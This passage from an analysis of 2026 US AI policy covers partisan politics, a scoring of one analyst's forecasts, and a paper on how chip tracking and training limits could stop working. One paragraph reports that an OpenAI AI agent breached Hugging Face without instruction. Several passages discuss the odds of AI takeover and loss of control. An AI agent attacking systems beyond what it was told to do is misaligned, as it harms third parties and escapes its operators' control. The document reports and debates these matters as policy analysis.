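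The public campaign of 2026 reached both parties' populist wings. Bloom reports in *Artificial Intelligence can be New York City’s Ally* that Sanders and Bannon appeared at the same Washington event in September to demand urgent action on AI. Most elected Republicans held back, and Trump called the extinction warnings a hoax. The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* describes Democrats loudly leading the response.

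Neither approach has kept the issue out of party politics. It seems to matter more whether Republicans help write a proposal from the start. The July version of the FRONTIER Act had three sponsors from each party, but so far only Trahan has announced the stricter November version.

### Waiting for a disaster

The CeSIA post argues against saving money and goodwill until AI causes an accident, though an advocate might reasonably do so because aviation and nuclear safety rules mostly followed accidents. The post uses a test from the activist Holly Elmore, which holds that a warning can change someone's mind only if it shows something the person already believes would prove AI dangerous, is quick to recognise, and points to an obvious next step.

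OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face came soon after that post and roughly met the first two conditions. An AI agent attacking a company without being told to is easy to understand, and many lawmakers treated it as proof of danger. It did not meet the third condition, because supporters of audits, shutdown powers, incident reports and even open models all said the breach proved them right. According to Sun, people were aware of the breach by mid-August, but it was not yet a huge story. It became one after weeks of work by campaigners and journalists, more incidents and Coxon's resignation.

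Leicht also rejects waiting, but for a different reason. In the summer interview he said he saw few ways for loss of control to frighten politicians without already being catastrophic, so governments should act first. The breach is at least a partial counterexample, since it alarmed politicians and did limited damage, but Congress still passed nothing. After Mythos, Hashim had suggested in *Government control of AI has begun* that the White House's improvised decisions might themselves be the crisis that made Congress act. By early December, those decisions hadn't made Congress act either.

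### How Leicht's forecasts turned out

Leicht's case for patience depends partly on how well he can predict when politics will improve. At the start of 2026, he forecast deadlock until the midterms, a brief window after the new Congress met, and then chaos as the presidential primaries approached. The table compares his main predictions, from then and from the summer interview, with what happened.

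| Prediction | When he made it | Result by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Congress stays deadlocked until the midterms | Start of 2026 | Right; it passed no frontier safety law |
| Little else happens in AI policy apart from lawsuits | Start of 2026 | Wrong; Trump ordered voluntary testing, his administration took two models offline, and Illinois passed an audit law |
| Preemption has its best chance as part of a child safety bill | Start of 2026 | Doubtful; the main attempt offered frontier safety rules instead |
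| Alex Bores probably loses his New York primary | Start of 2026 | Right |
| The midterms don't clarify which AI policies voters want | Start of 2026 | Mostly right, except on data centers |
| The midterms may be fairly quiet on AI | Summer | Wrong |
| Catastrophic risk probably doesn't become a major political issue | Summer | Looks too cautious after September |
| A window opens in early 2027 and closes late that year | Start of 2026 | Too early to tell |

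The deadlock was fairly easy to predict, since Congress had passed no frontier AI law in the previous three years. His explanation was more impressive. He said Democrats would wait because they could get the same law or a better one after the election, and by June some of them were reasoning this way. He did not foresee that Trahan would negotiate anyway.

Leicht's wrong predictions all came from underestimating how quickly new models and incidents would change the politics. That is a problem for his strategy, because advocates who plan to settle the rules quietly need to know how long the issue will stay quiet. His tone changed after July, and in *Locked Down* he wrote that "small things keep going wrong while big risks are getting closer".

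Forecasters disagree about the policy window expected in 2027. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) predicted the day after the midterms that a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act would pass in the first few months of 2027, and thought Trump might sign it. In *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, Revell (2026) notes that Trump can still veto any bill. Leicht had argued that a veto would hurt Vice President JD Vance's chances of succeeding Trump.

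Blair Levin, a former Federal Communications Commission official, was more doubtful on the panel with Thayer in October. He expected Democrats to refuse broad preemption and Trump to refuse a law without it. Evan Swarztrauber, a consultant who once advised the commission's chairman, suggested a compromise that would override state laws only on safety testing. Levin's doubt is better supported than Hashim's optimism about Trump, because Trump has demanded a single national standard for a year.

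### What governments could lose by waiting

Advocates who get the politics wrong can try again in another Congress, provided governments can still control the technology by then. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who works at MIRI, asks whether governments could. The paper starts with a plan for restraint. Governments would forbid training runs above a set amount of compute, move AI chips into data centers that inspectors can monitor, and restrict research that makes training cheaper. Rival countries would check each other's compliance. People could keep using existing models.

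He identifies fifteen developments that would make such a plan harder or impossible, in four groups:

- Governments lose track of chips through smuggling or wide sales, or cannot trust the equipment that monitors them.
- Limits on training stop working, because developers need less computing or can spread a training run across many small sites.
- Someone builds or releases a catastrophically dangerous model, which includes one that could greatly speed up the development of such a model.
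- Politics gets in the way, because the economy depends on AI, companies gain influence or rival countries refuse inspections.

The plan concentrates on training because training a model is much easier to detect than running one. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run. Once a model exists, its developer can delete it but can't prove to a rival government that no copy survives. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

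Limits on training also weaken over time. Estimates that Barnett cites put the yearly fall in the computing needed for a given level of capability at anywhere from 3-fold to 60-fold. If a dangerous model takes *C*₀ operations to train today and the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years it takes

$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{r^{t}}$$

Most provisions of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months. Over that time, the compute needed to train a model of a given capability would fall about 5-fold on the slowest estimate and about 465-fold on the fastest. If a limit of 10^26 operations just caught a dangerous model on the day the bill passed, it would have to drop to about 2 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^23, respectively, to catch an equally dangerous model 18 months later.

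Barnett rates five of the fifteen developments as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible. The five that are almost impossible to reverse are all technical, such as more efficient training methods and the release of a dangerous model. Three of the four reversible ones are political. A government can change its position on inspections, but it can't make researchers forget a method or recall a model thousands have downloaded. This is a reason not to wait for better politics, because even if the politics improve, the technical means of restraint may be gone by then.

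Barnett adds that nobody will be able to see the point of no return in advance, so he recommends acting early. He gives no dates or probabilities, so his argument shows that delay has a downside but not how large it is. He also accepts that close monitoring of training matters less to governments that would settle for legal liability or company reports.

Acting early also has risks. The policy writer Dean Ball, as summarised in the CeSIA post, worries that governments will lock in bad rules and wants much stronger evidence before they intervene. The post argues in response that if the chance of an AI takeover is about 50 percent, doing nothing is far more dangerous. Both positions are reasonable given their assumptions. Someone who puts the risk of takeover at 1 percent will tolerate more delay than someone who puts it at 50 percent, and better campaign tactics will not settle that disagreement.

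Barnett's recommendations are much milder than a pause. He wants governments to track chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, develop ways to monitor how data centers use chips, require companies to report capabilities and incidents, and start exchanging information with China. Some of these measures may be achievable without public alarm. The chip tracking in the Chip Security Act already has support in both parties, largely because of rivalry with China.
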